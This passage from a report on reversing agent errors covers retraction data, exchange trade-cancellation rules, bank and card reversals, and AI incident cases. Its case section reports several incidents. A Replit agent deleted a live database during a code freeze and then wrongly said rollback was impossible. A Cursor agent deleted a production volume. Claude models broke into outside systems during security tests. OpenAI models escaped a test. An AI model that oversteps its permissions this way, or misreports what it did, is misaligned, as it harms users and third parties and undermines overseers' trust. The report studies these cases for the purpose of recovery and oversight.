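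These percentages apply only to analyses that included a retracted trial, which are a small part of all medical evidence. A small change in a result can also change its statistical significance if the result was close to the conventional threshold. And a guideline can cite a distorted review without basing its advice on the distorted part, so the 157 documents did not necessarily all lead to wrong treatment.

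The results are still relevant to handling an agent's affected set. Roughly four in five analyses kept both their direction and their significance, because other trials supported the same conclusion. Withdrawing all 847 reviews would have discarded much sound work, but hundreds of wrong results would have remained if every review had been left in place. Recalculating the analyses was the only way to identify the wrong results, and it was possible because a meta-analysis lists its trials and the numbers it took from each. An agent's report that combines ten sources into a paragraph of advice seldom gives a reader enough detail to redo the work with one source removed.

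Authors also keep citing papers after a retraction. Hsiao and Schneider (2021), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, studied 7,813 retracted papers in biomedicine. Of the 13,252 passages they collected that cited one of these papers after its retraction, only 722 (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction. Authors wrote about the papers in much the same way before and after they were retracted. Some may have finished writing before the notice appeared, and a passing mention does little damage. But even allowing generously for such cases, most of these authors either didn't know about the retraction or chose not to mention it.

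An earlier case study by Schneider, Ye and colleagues (2020) followed one fraudulent trial, about omega-3 fatty acids for lung disease, for 11 years after its retraction in 2008. Of 112 later papers citing the trial whose wording the researchers could check, 107 didn't mention the retraction. In a sample of 152 papers that cited some of those papers, the researchers found 23 that might have passed on the false findings without citing the original trial. A tool that scans reference lists for retracted papers would not flag these 23. Similarly, an agent's conclusion can remain in another agent's memory after the operator has deleted its source.

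On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased AI model, and the next day it withdrew three of them over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported. Few retractions come that fast. The fraudulent omega-3 trial stood for about three years before its journal retracted it. Readers had only a day to build on the three manuscripts, and mathematicians would want to check a surprising proof before using it anyway. But a fast withdrawal doesn't reveal who had already read them. Anyone who downloaded one of the three on the first day still has the faulty version, and will have to hear about the withdrawal or find the wrong sign themselves.

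## Records of cancelled trades and returned payments

Shares and bank deposits, unlike a downloaded paper, are entries in records, and whoever keeps the records may be able to reverse a mistaken transfer. Stock exchanges and payment networks have written rules for this, but they allow fewer reversals than one might expect, for reasons that also apply to an agent's orders and payments.

### How a trade becomes final

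A share trade passes through several stages:

- *Execution.* An exchange's computer matches an order to buy with an order to sell, which fixes the price and the number of shares. Nothing has changed hands yet.
- *Clearing.* A clearing house steps in between the two sides, so that it owes shares to the buyer and money to the seller. It then works out what each firm owes across all its trades.
- *Settlement.* The shares and the money move. In the US, this has normally happened one business day after the trade since May 2024.
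- *Finality.* From this point nobody can simply undo the transfer. Getting the money back takes a new transfer in the other direction, which is a compensation.

Cancelling a trade before settlement is technically easy, because no shares or money have moved. But traders act on an execution within seconds, by reselling the shares or by *hedging*, which means making another trade to offset the risk of the first.

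Suppose a share normally worth $40 collapses for a few minutes. A trader buys it at $15 and sells it at $30, for a gain of $15. The exchange then cancels the purchase because $15 was too far below the normal price, but lets the sale stand. The trader now has to deliver a share they don't own. The price is back at $40 by then, so they buy one and lose $10.

Cancelling the sale as well would protect the trader, but it would take the share from whoever paid $30, who may have resold it too. This is like a cascading abort in a database, except that every later step has already committed. Exchanges therefore cancel only the most extreme trades and leave traders to deal with the consequences.

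### The US rule on clearly erroneous trades

US exchanges can cancel a trade that is "clearly erroneous", meaning it has an obvious error in a term such as the price, the number of shares or which security was traded. Since October 2022, they have rarely been able to do so during regular hours, from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. They rely instead on price bands, which block trades too far from the average price of the previous five minutes, and a trade inside the bands normally stands.

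NYSE Chicago, an exchange in the New York Stock Exchange group, gave the reasons in a filing published by the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), as *Self-Regulatory Organizations; NYSE Chicago, Inc.; Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness* (2022). The exchange argued that bands could be considered better protection than cancellation because they prevent bad trades. Traders had also complained that an exchange could cancel a trade the bands had allowed.

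An exchange can still review trades made in regular hours if a security has no price bands, the bands were unavailable, a technical fault allowed a trade outside them, or trading was officially halted. It can also do so if it calculated the bands from a wrong starting price. In one of the filing's examples, a company merges every ten of its shares into one. The old shares closed at $5, so the new ones should be worth about $50, but they open at $5. The bands run from $4.50 to $5.50, so they don't block trades near $5. An exchange officer can then substitute $50 as the reference price and cancel the trades. An automatic check on an AI agent's payments could fail in the same way if it compared each payment with a wrong figure.

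NYSE's *Rules of the New York Stock Exchange LLC*, as amended in 2022, lay down the procedure:

1. The firm that made the mistake files a written request within 30 minutes of the trade, giving the details and its reasons.
2. If the request meets the guidelines, the exchange tells the other side, generally within another 30 minutes.
3. An officer compares the price with a *reference price*, usually that of the last sale before the disputed trade. The officer generally decides within 30 minutes of the request, and at the latest by the start of regular trading the next day.
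4. Either side can appeal within 30 minutes of hearing the decision. The panel consists of the exchange's chief regulatory officer, or a stand-in, and two people from member firms with no connection to the trade. A firm that appeals and loses pays $500.

Some decisions cannot be appealed, including those several exchanges make jointly when so many trades are involved that the market needs an immediate answer. Either side can still take its dispute to arbitration.

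The percentages come from a table that exchanges share with FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers. FINRA's *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities* applies them to trades made away from an exchange:

| Reference price or event | Regular hours, for stocks without price bands | Outside regular hours |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $25 | 10% | 20% |
| Over $25 and up to $50 | 5% | 10% |
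| Over $50 | 3% | 6% |
| 5 to 19 securities within five minutes | 10% | 10% |
| 20 or more securities within five minutes | 30% | 30% |

### One trade cancelled and one that stands

In this invented example, a share last sold for $40 at 8 a.m., before regular hours, so the threshold is 10%. Two firms' software then overpays for 1,000 shares each, one firm at $44.50 and the other at $43.50. Both firms complain within 30 minutes, and the officer measures each price against the same $40:

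(44.50 − 40) / 40 = 11.25%, so the exchange cancels the trade

(43.50 − 40) / 40 = 8.75%, so the trade stands

The firm that made the larger mistake gets all its money back, while the other has overpaid by $3,500. If the first firm had complained after 35 minutes, it would probably have lost its $4,500 too. The exchange can accept requests up to an hour after the trade, but mainly when the price was off by more than three times the threshold, or 30% here.

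At 11 a.m., however, bands of 10% around $40 would prevent any trade above $44. The order at $44.50 would not go through, but the one at $43.50 would, and that trade would stand.

The definition covers errors in quantity and identity, but the percentages measure only price. A firm that buys 10,000 shares instead of 1,000 at the market price is therefore unlikely to get the trade cancelled. Many of an agent's mistakes, such as paying the right amount to the wrong supplier, also involve no error in price, so a reference price would not reveal them.

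The rule does contain something close to an affected set. If trades over several days all relied on the same badly wrong information about a share issue, FINRA must cancel all of them, whatever their prices. But it must act by the start of trading on the day after the last trade, and it can't cancel any that have already settled. Because trades settle after one day, most of those in a week-long run could no longer be cancelled.

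Overnight trading will bring back some of the uncertainty that the 2022 change removed. Major US exchanges were due to begin it late on Sunday, December 6, 2026, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). For most stocks, the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets price bands based on the closing price and the last sale at 7:45 p.m. The bottom band is 20% below the lower of the two, and the top band is 20% above the higher. If both prices were $40, trades could occur between $32 and $48. But Nasdaq will also apply its clearly erroneous rules at night, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing* (2026). If it uses its usual thresholds for trading outside regular hours, it could cancel a purchase at $44.50 even though the bands allowed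 it.

### May 6, 2010

The current rules grew out of the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010. Shortly after 2:30 p.m., US share prices fell more than 5% within minutes and then recovered. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the futures and stock market regulators, found that about 86% of securities stayed within 10% of their 2:40 p.m. price. The rest fell further, and some traded at one cent. Many of the worst prices may have been *stub quotes*, placeholder offers that dealers post because they must quote a price, without expecting anyone to accept.

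As the markets closed, officials from the exchanges agreed to cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at prices at least 60% away from the earlier price, the SEC told Congress. They cancelled 20,761 trades in 326 securities, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments*. About 70% of the securities that had fallen at least 60% were exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of investments and trade like shares.

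The exchanges had the power to cancel trades, but they chose the 60% threshold only after the trades had been made. Someone who sold a $40 share for $16 got it back, while someone who sold at $17 lost $23 a share. During the crash, nobody could have known which trades would be cancelled. The two regulators observed later that year that uncertainty about cancellations can affect traders' strategies and their willingness to keep trading. Buyers who step in during a collapse help to stop it, but they have less reason to do so if an exchange may later cancel their purchase and leave the resale in place.

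The SEC (2010) recorded that by September 2010 the exchanges had filed rule changes to set clearer standards and limit their own discretion. Events involving 20 or more stocks now have a fixed 30% threshold.

In the futures market, an automatic safeguard at CME, the exchange for the main futures contract on the S&P 500 share index, paused trading in that contract for five seconds at 2:45:28 p.m. The price then rebounded. CME Group (2010) testified a few days later that it had not cancelled or repriced any trades, and that no firm had reported an error. So no trader was left with half of a pair of trades because CME had cancelled the other half. The pause doesn't fully explain why the outcome was simpler than in the stock market, because the futures contract trades on one exchange, whereas each stock trades in many places at once.

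### Knight Capital, 2012

On August 1, 2012, the broker Knight Capital began using new trading software. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers. Old code on that server started running again and kept sending orders without registering that they had been filled. In about 45 minutes, while handling 212 customer orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It lost over $460 million.

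Knight's staff made the problem worse when they tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Those servers then began sending faulty orders as well. A rollback is dangerous when the version it restores is itself flawed.

More than 20 stocks were involved, so the 30% threshold applied, and the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six. Most of the others had traded close to market prices, and the people on the other side could not have known that Knight's orders were a mistake. Knight therefore bore nearly the whole loss. It needed a $400 million rescue within days, and a rival later took it over.

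As intended, the threshold adopted after 2010 let everyone work out quickly which trades would stand. It also left the cost with Knight, the only party that could have prevented the fault. The SEC fined Knight $12 million for breaking a rule that required brokers to maintain risk controls. Bloomberg Law notes that the SEC had adopted this rule in November 2010, partly because of erroneous orders.

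### When the exchange is at fault

On January 24, 2023, the New York Stock Exchange's main system began the day as if the opening auctions had already taken place, because staff had left a backup system running. These auctions gather orders and set a single opening price for each stock. Without them, shares in large companies such as Walmart and McDonald's jumped or fell sharply within seconds.

The exchange cancelled more than 4,000 trades in about 250 stocks. According to NYSE Chicago's filing with the SEC, the opening price normally provides the starting point for the day's price bands. A missed opening auction therefore also weakens those bands, which are supposed to make cancellation unnecessary. Firms could seek compensation from the exchange under a separate rule for losses caused by its systems. An operator whose agent has made bad trades usually has no fund for compensating the people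 it traded with.

The London Metal Exchange (LME) went much further in March 2022, when it cancelled about $12 billion of nickel trades. Nickel had cost less than $30,000 a tonne a few days earlier. Early on March 8 it passed $100,000, as firms that had bet on a fall, among them a large Chinese producer, rushed to buy nickel to close their positions. The exchange stopped nickel trading at 8:15 a.m. and then cancelled every trade made since midnight. It argued that the market had become disorderly and that, at those prices, its members would have had to provide almost $20 billion in extra security, and it expected several of them to default.

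Cancelling all of that morning's nickel trades spared the London Metal Exchange a dispute over the price above which to cancel. If a firm had both bought and sold nickel on the exchange that morning, both trades were cancelled. But a firm that had sold on the exchange and bought elsewhere lost the sale and still had the purchase. The main losers were those who had sold at the high prices. Elliott, a hedge fund, sought $456 million, and the trading firm Jane Street sought about $15 million. The High Court in London rejected both claims in November 2023, holding that the exchange's rules gave it the power to cancel and that it had used that power lawfully. The Court of Appeal dismissed Elliott's appeal in October 2024.

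In March 2025, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority fined the exchange £9.2 million for poor controls. Only junior staff had been on duty overnight, and they had widened and then suspended the price bands, which sped up the rise. The cancellation was lawful, but the exchange might not have needed it if it had kept the bands in place and had senior staff on duty.

### Returned bank payments

Bank payments can be reversed for longer than trades can be cancelled, because the recipient of a wrong payment has usually done less with it in the first half hour than a trader has done with a wrong trade. Most US payroll and bill payments go through the Automated Clearing House (ACH), and Nacha, an industry body, sets the rules. A sender can ask its bank for a reversal within five banking days of settlement, but only for listed errors, such as a duplicate, a wrong amount or a wrong recipient, and regretting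 a purchase isn't one of them.

An ACH reversal is also a compensation, and the recipient's bank can return the request unpaid if the account is empty. Requesting a reversal within the five-day deadline therefore doesn't guarantee recovery.

In the invented case of the accounting agent that makes 100 wrong payments a day, suppose the payments are ACH payments that settle the same day, and every day is a banking day. If staff notice after four days, they can request reversals of all 400. If they notice on the eighth day, they can request reversals of only the 600 from days three to eight, because the deadline has passed for the 200 from days one and two.

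Payments that someone else takes from an account follow different rules. A consumer generally has 60 days to dispute an unauthorized ACH withdrawal, but a business has only about two banking days. A company whose agent gave its account details to a fraudster would need to check the account almost every day.

### Card disputes and purchases by agents

Card payments can be reversed for more reasons and over a longer period. A cardholder who disputes a charge asks their own bank for a *chargeback*, which takes the money back from the merchant's bank. The merchant can contest it with evidence, and if the banks still disagree, the card network decides. On Visa and Mastercard, the cardholder's bank often has 120 days to file a chargeback, depending on the type of dispute. Accepted reasons include fraud, goods that never arrived or don't match their description, and duplicate charges.

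Card chargebacks work between strangers because every merchant has to accept the network's rules to take cards. If the merchant has disappeared, the merchant's bank has to pay, so the customer can be refunded even if the money is no longer where it was first sent.

An agent's honest mistake fits none of these reasons well. The $31 eggs that OpenAI's Operator bought were real, and the user had given the agent access to the account. The shop had done nothing wrong, and a chargeback would have made it bear the cost of the agent's mistake.

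The networks' plans deal with this mainly by collecting better evidence. In April 2025, Visa and Mastercard each announced a scheme that gives a purchasing agent a restricted substitute for the user's card number. Visa said that data sent at the time of purchase would help it enforce the user's limits and manage disputes. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced that September, has the user sign a digital "mandate" stating what the agent may buy. If the user had signed a $10 limit, the eggs would clearly have exceeded the agent's authority, and the user could have argued that the purchase was unauthorized. Without a limit, the signed record might help the shop by showing that the user had allowed the purchase. These announcements did not create a separate right to a refund when an agent stays within its limits but misunderstands what the user wanted.

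### Bithumb's mistaken bitcoin

On February 6, 2026, the South Korean cryptocurrency exchange Bithumb tried to give customers small cash prizes. It entered the amounts in bitcoin instead of won and credited 695 customers with a total of 620,000 bitcoin, worth more than $40 billion. This was far more bitcoin than it held. Some customers sold at once, and the price on Bithumb briefly fell by well over 10%.

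Bithumb froze the accounts within about 35 minutes and soon reported that it had taken back 99.7% of the bitcoin. Customers had already sold the other 0.3%, or 1,788 bitcoin, but Bithumb recovered most of their value.

Few retractions come close to that rate, but the conditions were unusually good. The credits were entries in Bithumb's own database and had never moved on the public bitcoin network, where no administrator can reverse a transfer. Bithumb alone kept the record and controlled every account. It could see the error immediately and had little reason to doubt that the credits were a mistake. A platform's power to reverse sales between customers depends on its contract, and in *Quoine v B2C2* a Singapore court held that another exchange had no right to cancel its customers' trades. Money is also harder to recover once it has been sent to another institution. Citibank, which mistakenly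 paid Revlon's lenders in 2020, had to win an appeal to recover what some of them had kept.

### Finality against cancellation

The main argument for finality, which NYSE Chicago made to the SEC in 2022, is that people can safely base later decisions on a trade only if it will stand. The flash crash shows the danger of cancelling trades, because buyers who can't rely on their purchases may stop buying when they are most needed. Finality also makes firms careful, and Knight's rivals had good reason to check their own servers after August 2012.

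Those reasons are weaker when the person who loses had no control over the mistake. On May 6, some investors may have sold near the bottom because they had left standing instructions to sell at whatever price was available if the price dropped. Cancelling such trades upsets few reasonable expectations, because traders don't plan on buying shares in a sound company for a cent. Even NYSE Chicago accepts in its filing that investors need some way to escape clearly erroneous prices when the bands fail.

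Supporters of cancellation can also cite the nickel trades, which might have ruined firms that had nothing to do with the original bet if they had been allowed to stand. But the exchange had only forecast those defaults, and cancellation moved the loss to the sellers. The exchange also made this decision after its own controls had failed, and an operator that judges whether to cancel its own agent's orders raises the same concern.

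The case is stronger for making transactions final by default, with narrow exceptions written down beforehand. The threshold for an exception doesn't have to be perfectly fair. The 60% threshold used in 2010 and the 30% threshold used in 2012 both left some people with heavy losses, but in 2012 traders could look up the rule that morning.

### What an agent working across many services lacks

Reversals worked best when both sides were bound by the same rules, a central record showed what had happened, deadlines were short, and the criteria for an error were set in advance. An agent that works across many services can rarely rely on all four conditions.

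| Condition | Share trades, bank payments and cards | An agent working across many services |
|---|---|---|
| One rulebook | Everyone accepts it in order to take part | Each bank, shop and software supplier has its own terms |
| Central record | The exchange or network holds matching details of both sides | The operator's log stops where another company's begins |
| Deadline | From 30 minutes to several months, known beforehand | Different for each action, and none for an email |
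| Test for an error | A percentage or a list of reasons | Usually none for a wrong message, record or report |

Suppose an agent misreads a stock count, orders 5,000 chairs, pays a deposit by ACH transfer, books a lorry with a card and emails a customer that delivery is on Friday. The deposit went to the right supplier in the amount the agent intended, so an ACH reversal is probably not available. The haulier did nothing wrong, so a chargeback is doubtful. No rule covers the email to the customer. If the supplier agrees to cancel the order but the haulier keeps its fee, the operator is in the same position as a trader whose purchase was cancelled while the matching sale still stands.

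An operator can create some of these conditions with companies it deals with often. It could agree with the chair supplier that either side may cancel an order more than five times the usual size within two hours, and that the supplier won't start work before then. Both would need to record the order under the same number. The agreement would have stopped this order cheaply, but it would not bind the haulier or cover an order of the usual size for the wrong chairs.

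## Case reports of agents and automated schemes whose actions were reversed

Few operators have reversal rules like those of exchanges and card networks, so most have to improvise after a fault. Case reports show how operators do this, but they are the least systematic evidence because the cases weren't chosen at random and the people reporting them often have something to defend.

### Agents that deleted data

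Replit runs a platform on which an AI agent builds apps from a user's instructions. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was nine days into building an app when he found that the agent had deleted the app's live database, even though he had ordered a "code freeze", meaning that nothing was to change. Tom's Hardware reported that the database held records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. The affected records were all in one place, so nobody had to search for them.

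When Lemkin asked about getting the data back, the agent wrongly answered that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work," Lemkin posted on July 18, in a message that LatestLY reproduced. Two accounts agree that the data came back but differ on who restored it. Fortune (2025) wrote that Lemkin recovered it manually, while a Fast Company article, which Universidad de Alicante's *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* quotes, credited Replit.

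The wrong answer could have done more harm than the deletion, because if Lemkin had kept believing it, he might have spent weeks collecting the records again. Replit's documentation already explained that a rollback covers database changes, and The Stack criticized him for taking the agent's word for it. An agent can give a confident answer about backups without having checked them, so an operator should ask the provider.

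PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for bookings, payments and customer records. On April 24, 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 found a mismatch in its credentials while working on a test version of the system. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company, but the volume held the live database. The deletion took nine seconds, according to PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, whose account ETC Maryland republished. Within ten minutes, Crane had noticed and publicly appealed to Railway's chief executive.

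The affected set was again easy to identify, but it included the backups, because Railway stored them in the same volume. The newest copy that PocketOS could restore was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, drivers arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those businesses rebuild the bookings from Stripe payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. These outside records partly substituted for provenance, though nobody had planned them for that purpose.

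Restoring the old copy also created a mismatch between PocketOS and Stripe. Recent customers were missing from the PocketOS database, but Stripe still had records of them and kept billing them. Crane expected the cleanup to take weeks. Tests of rollback tools produced a similar mismatch when the software restored an agent's memory but not its files.

Crane wrote his account before Railway recovered the data. Railway's chief executive stepped in on Sunday evening, according to Upsun, another hosting company, and Crane posted news of the recovery on April 27. Tom's Hardware described the recovery as apparently complete. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, said the customer was "back up with all their data". He explained that the deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups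 at another site.

The lasting loss was therefore mostly time, including a Saturday of business at the rental companies. PocketOS would also have had to merge the recovered database with the bookings that people had rebuilt or taken since Friday, but Abdelwahab doesn't discuss how it did this. Railway now waits 48 hours before carrying out deletions requested by software, as it already did for deletions made by hand on its website.

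Initial assessments at both Replit and PocketOS that recovery was impossible or nearly so proved too pessimistic. In Sweden, a television season was unrecoverable, though an agent may not have been involved. On October 14, 2026, the newspaper Aftonbladet quoted unnamed sources who blamed an AI agent for deleting the finished edit of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality show. Örn (2026), in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*, summarized the claim that the production company had let an agent into its server and many hundreds of days of work were lost.

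The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a technical breakdown but knew nothing of an agent, and Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) treated the claim as disputed from the start. TV4 then investigated and blamed "the human factor". Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* includes that finding, though its headline still attributes the deletion to an agent. Priestley's *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (2026) reported that TV4 had denied the story outright by October 19. The claim may have originated with the production company, Mastiff, which at first suspected an agent, according to Zazoom's *Reality svedese sparita un’intera stagione* (2026). A server log showing which account gave the command would settle the matter.

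The outcome is less disputed. The loss came to light about five weeks before the planned premiere on November 22. The backup had failed, so all of the editors' work was lost. The raw footage survived, which made it possible to redo the work, but TV4 told Prada (2026, *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season*) that the whole season needed re-editing and would not air until 2027.

### Anthropic's search of past runs

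In the deletion cases, the owner of the data noticed quickly because something stopped working. The break-ins by Claude models during security tests went unnoticed for longer, and Anthropic started looking for them only after OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its own models had escaped from a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and its later assessment give the sequence:

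| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| July 23 | Anthropic begins searching old transcripts and stops all its cybersecurity tests |
| July 24 | It has identified three incidents, the earliest from April |
| July 27 | It notifies Irregular, the company that built the tests, and tries to notify the three victims, reaching two |
| July 30 | It publishes its findings |
| August | It finds a batch of transcripts that the search had missed, and a fourth incident from January |
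| September 9 | It reports that it has notified all affected parties |

The fourth victim therefore went about seven months without a warning. Such delays happened partly because nobody had been reading most of the records. Before July, Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests but generally ran automated reviews only on a sample of transcripts afterward, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

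After the fourth incident, Anthropic widened the search from about 141,000 transcripts to about 481 million. Reading all of them closely would have taken too long, so a quick scan first looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude then reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Finding known cases again is a useful test of a search, but it does not rule out a case that showed none of the signs the quick scan looked for.

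One of the models had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site from which most programmers install Python software. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, long before Anthropic knew of it. By then 15 outside systems had installed and run it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that test new packages in isolation, so the harm was smaller than it could have been. But one of the systems leaked credentials, which the model used to get into that company's database. Removing a package doesn't cancel stolen credentials, so their owner has to learn of the theft and replace them.

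Anthropic also had to correct its first report. In July it reported that a model had reached a database with several hundred rows of real data at one company. In September it added that the model had changed records and deleted a user's account. A company can restore an account, but it can't take back the user records that the model had downloaded. Anthropic also conceded that its July statements about what the models had believed were too firm. Publishing early warned the victims and other laboratories sooner, but the notice was partly wrong.

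### Court orders with invented quotations

Two US federal judges withdrew orders in July 2025 after lawyers found errors that came from AI tools. Court staff had used chatbots for research and drafting, so no agent acted alone, but the orders carried a judge's authority and other people could rely on them.

In New Jersey, Judge Julien Neals ruled on June 30 that shareholders could proceed with a lawsuit against CorMedix, a drug company. On July 22 a lawyer for the company sent the court a list of errors in the opinion, including misstated case outcomes and quotations that did not appear in the cited decisions. Neals withdrew the opinion the next day. In the 23 days it stood, shareholders suing another drug company, Outlook Therapeutics, had submitted it to support their own case. There is no sign that a judge relied on it.

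On July 20, Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programs in public schools. Two days later the state's lawyers pointed out that the order named plaintiffs who were not in the case and quoted words that were not in the law. Wingate soon replaced it with a corrected order that reached the same result, and took the original off the public docket, the court's list of filings. This kept new readers from relying on the original but made it harder to see what had changed. Nobody appears to have cited the original in another case before it was replaced.

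The cause became public only in October, when the two judges answered questions from Senator Chuck Grassley. A law school intern had used ChatGPT for the New Jersey opinion, and a law clerk had used Perplexity for the Mississippi order. Both courts had issued the drafts before doing their usual checks.

The New Jersey errors lasted three weeks even though the losing side's lawyers had strong reason to check the citations and knew how. Most people who receive an agent's report have less reason to check it. The withdrawals also covered only the two orders that lawyers had complained about. Dockets don't record how each draft was written, so a court would need some other record to find out whether the same staff had used AI on other orders.

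### Robodebt and MiDAS

Two government systems made wrong decisions about far more people, in the tens or hundreds of thousands. Both applied fixed rules, so neither was an AI agent, but they show what a reversal involves when one fault affects that many people.

Australia's Robodebt scheme began in July 2015. It compared the income that people on benefits had reported for each fortnight with their yearly income in tax records. Where it had no fortnightly details, it divided the yearly figure by 26. If someone earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then correctly reported no income during six months on benefits, averaging would assign A$1,000 to every fortnight, including the 13 without work. The person would appear to have hidden A$13,000, and the scheme would demand some of the benefits back.

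Complaints became widespread within months of the scheme's national launch in 2016. In 2017 a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals found several times that averaging could not prove a debt. Each decision removed only one person's debt, and the government neither appealed nor ended the scheme. It stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, when it was about to concede a test case in court.

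In May 2020 the Australian government announced refunds of A$721 million to about 373,000 people. It used its own records to find people whose debts were based wholly or partly on averaged income, and it promised to repay them all without first checking whether any had actually been overpaid. A judge later put the unlawful debts at A$1.76 billion, raised against about 433,000 people. About 381,000 of them had paid a total of about A$751 million.

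In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency started using a system called MiDAS to look for fraud. When a worker's details didn't match an employer's, the system sent the worker a questionnaire, often through an online account the worker no longer used. It could treat a missing reply as a sign of fraud. The agency then demanded the benefits back, along with interest and a penalty of up to four times that amount, and took money from wages and tax refunds. Successful appeals and a lawsuit exposed the problem in 2015, and the agency stopped making fraud findings automatically.

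Michigan didn't cancel the findings as a group. Staff reviewed them individually and finished in August 2017, with these results:

| How the agency had made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share wrong | Approximate number wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| Total | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

The agency repaid about $21 million. Its figures show that findings involving a person were still wrong almost half the time, which is a reason for caution about relying on human review as a safeguard. The findings with and without human involvement may have come from different kinds of cases, so the difference in their error rates doesn't measure how much human involvement helped.

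Case-by-case review kept about 18,700 findings that the agency still considered sound. Blanket cancellation would have cleared those people too, at least until staff looked at their cases again. But among the findings made by computer alone, the review overturned nearly six for every one it upheld, and many of the people wrongly accused waited years for an answer. If a sample shows an error rate like that, it makes more sense to cancel everything at once and then reopen the few cases with independent evidence. If most decisions are probably right, the agency can do less harm by suspending collection for everyone and reviewing each case. An operator whose agent has wrongly closed thousands of customer accounts could also check a sample before choosing between these approaches.

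Australia's blanket refund avoided a separate inquiry into each debt, but it came almost five years after the scheme began. Michigan's review ended almost four years after MiDAS started. Most of the Australian delay came before anyone decided to make the refunds, so a faster method of reversal would have saved little time.

Payments also repaired only part of the harm. A royal commission, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, heard from the mothers of two young men who killed themselves after the Australian government pursued them for debts under Robodebt. In Michigan, some of the accused went bankrupt, and a later refund doesn't undo a bankruptcy. Compensation came late and was often small. A 2020 settlement in Australia added A$112 million to the refunds, which is less than A$300 for each person who had paid, even before legal costs. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another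 A$475 million. Michigan agreed to a $20 million settlement in 2022, nine years after MiDAS started.

### Which cases become public

Lemkin and Crane told their stories to a large online audience while they were still trying to recover their data. This may have helped Crane get the attention of Railway's chief executive. Other customers who lost data have had less success on Railway's help forum. When persone950, in *Database Recovery*, asked for help after a mistaken deletion, Railway replied automatically that it does not recover data lost through a user's own actions. A customer writing as docrocket-mad, in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, got a similar answer, then cited the PocketOS recovery and asked for an engineer. In *URGENT*, a customer on the free plan learned that there was no internal copy to restore from. These three threads don't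 show how often Railway refuses, but they suggest that the PocketOS recovery was better than an ordinary customer should expect.

Deletions are also overrepresented because people notice them. A deleted database stops a business within minutes, and Knight Capital's faulty trades were just as obvious. An agent that files 3% of invoices under the wrong supplier causes no outage, and the company may correct the few errors it finds without telling anyone and never find the rest.

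An invented example shows how far this can distort the apparent success of reversals. Suppose agents cause 100 deletions and 1,000 quiet errors in a year. Owners recover from 80 of the deletions but correct only 100 of the quiet errors. Half of the deletions become public, as does one quiet error in a hundred, whatever the outcome:

| | Cases | Reversed | Public cases | Public and reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
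| Deletions | 100 | 80 | 50 | 40 |
| Quiet errors | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| Total | 1,100 | 180 | 60 | 41 |

A researcher who studied only the public cases would find that 68% ended in a reversal, when the true figure is 16%. If newspapers preferred stories in which the data was never recovered, the public cases could instead understate the share of reversals.

Many lists and counts of agent incidents come from companies that sell protection against them. Madden's *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (2026), written for the database-tool maker Prisma, presents Prisma's new version as a remedy for the deletions it lists. *When Your AI Agent Has a Bad Day* (2026), from the data company Snowflake, uses the same danger to introduce the company's backup features. Upsun retold the PocketOS story to promote its backups, and ETC Maryland, which also sells hosting, placed an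 offer to assess readers' recovery plans above Crane's account. Even when the incidents are real, the counts can mislead, because companies that sell backups have good reason to collect deletions but little reason to include other agent errors, such as emails sent by mistake.

Independent collections are also limited to what becomes public. The AI Incident Database (2026) lists the malicious PyPI package under July 30, the day Anthropic disclosed it, because it uses the disclosure date as a fallback. An exposure window calculated from that entry would omit all the time before the disclosure. The entry also links to 16 reports of a single event, so counting reports instead of incidents would make the problem look larger. A list compiled from headlines in mid-October would have included the Swedish television season.

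Operators could produce better figures from their own records by counting every reversal they attempt, including routine ones. Of these cases, Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts comes closest to such a count, although it looked for only one kind of failure.

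## Court rulings and statutes on whether a reversal stands

Lemkin and PocketOS recovered their databases without taking anything from anyone else. Reversing a payment or an order does take something from the other party, who may refuse to return it or sue to get it back. A court then has to decide whether that party can keep what the faulty agent gave it, which depends mainly on whether the two parties had a valid contract and what the recipient knew at the time.

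### Deals made after an agent loses its authority

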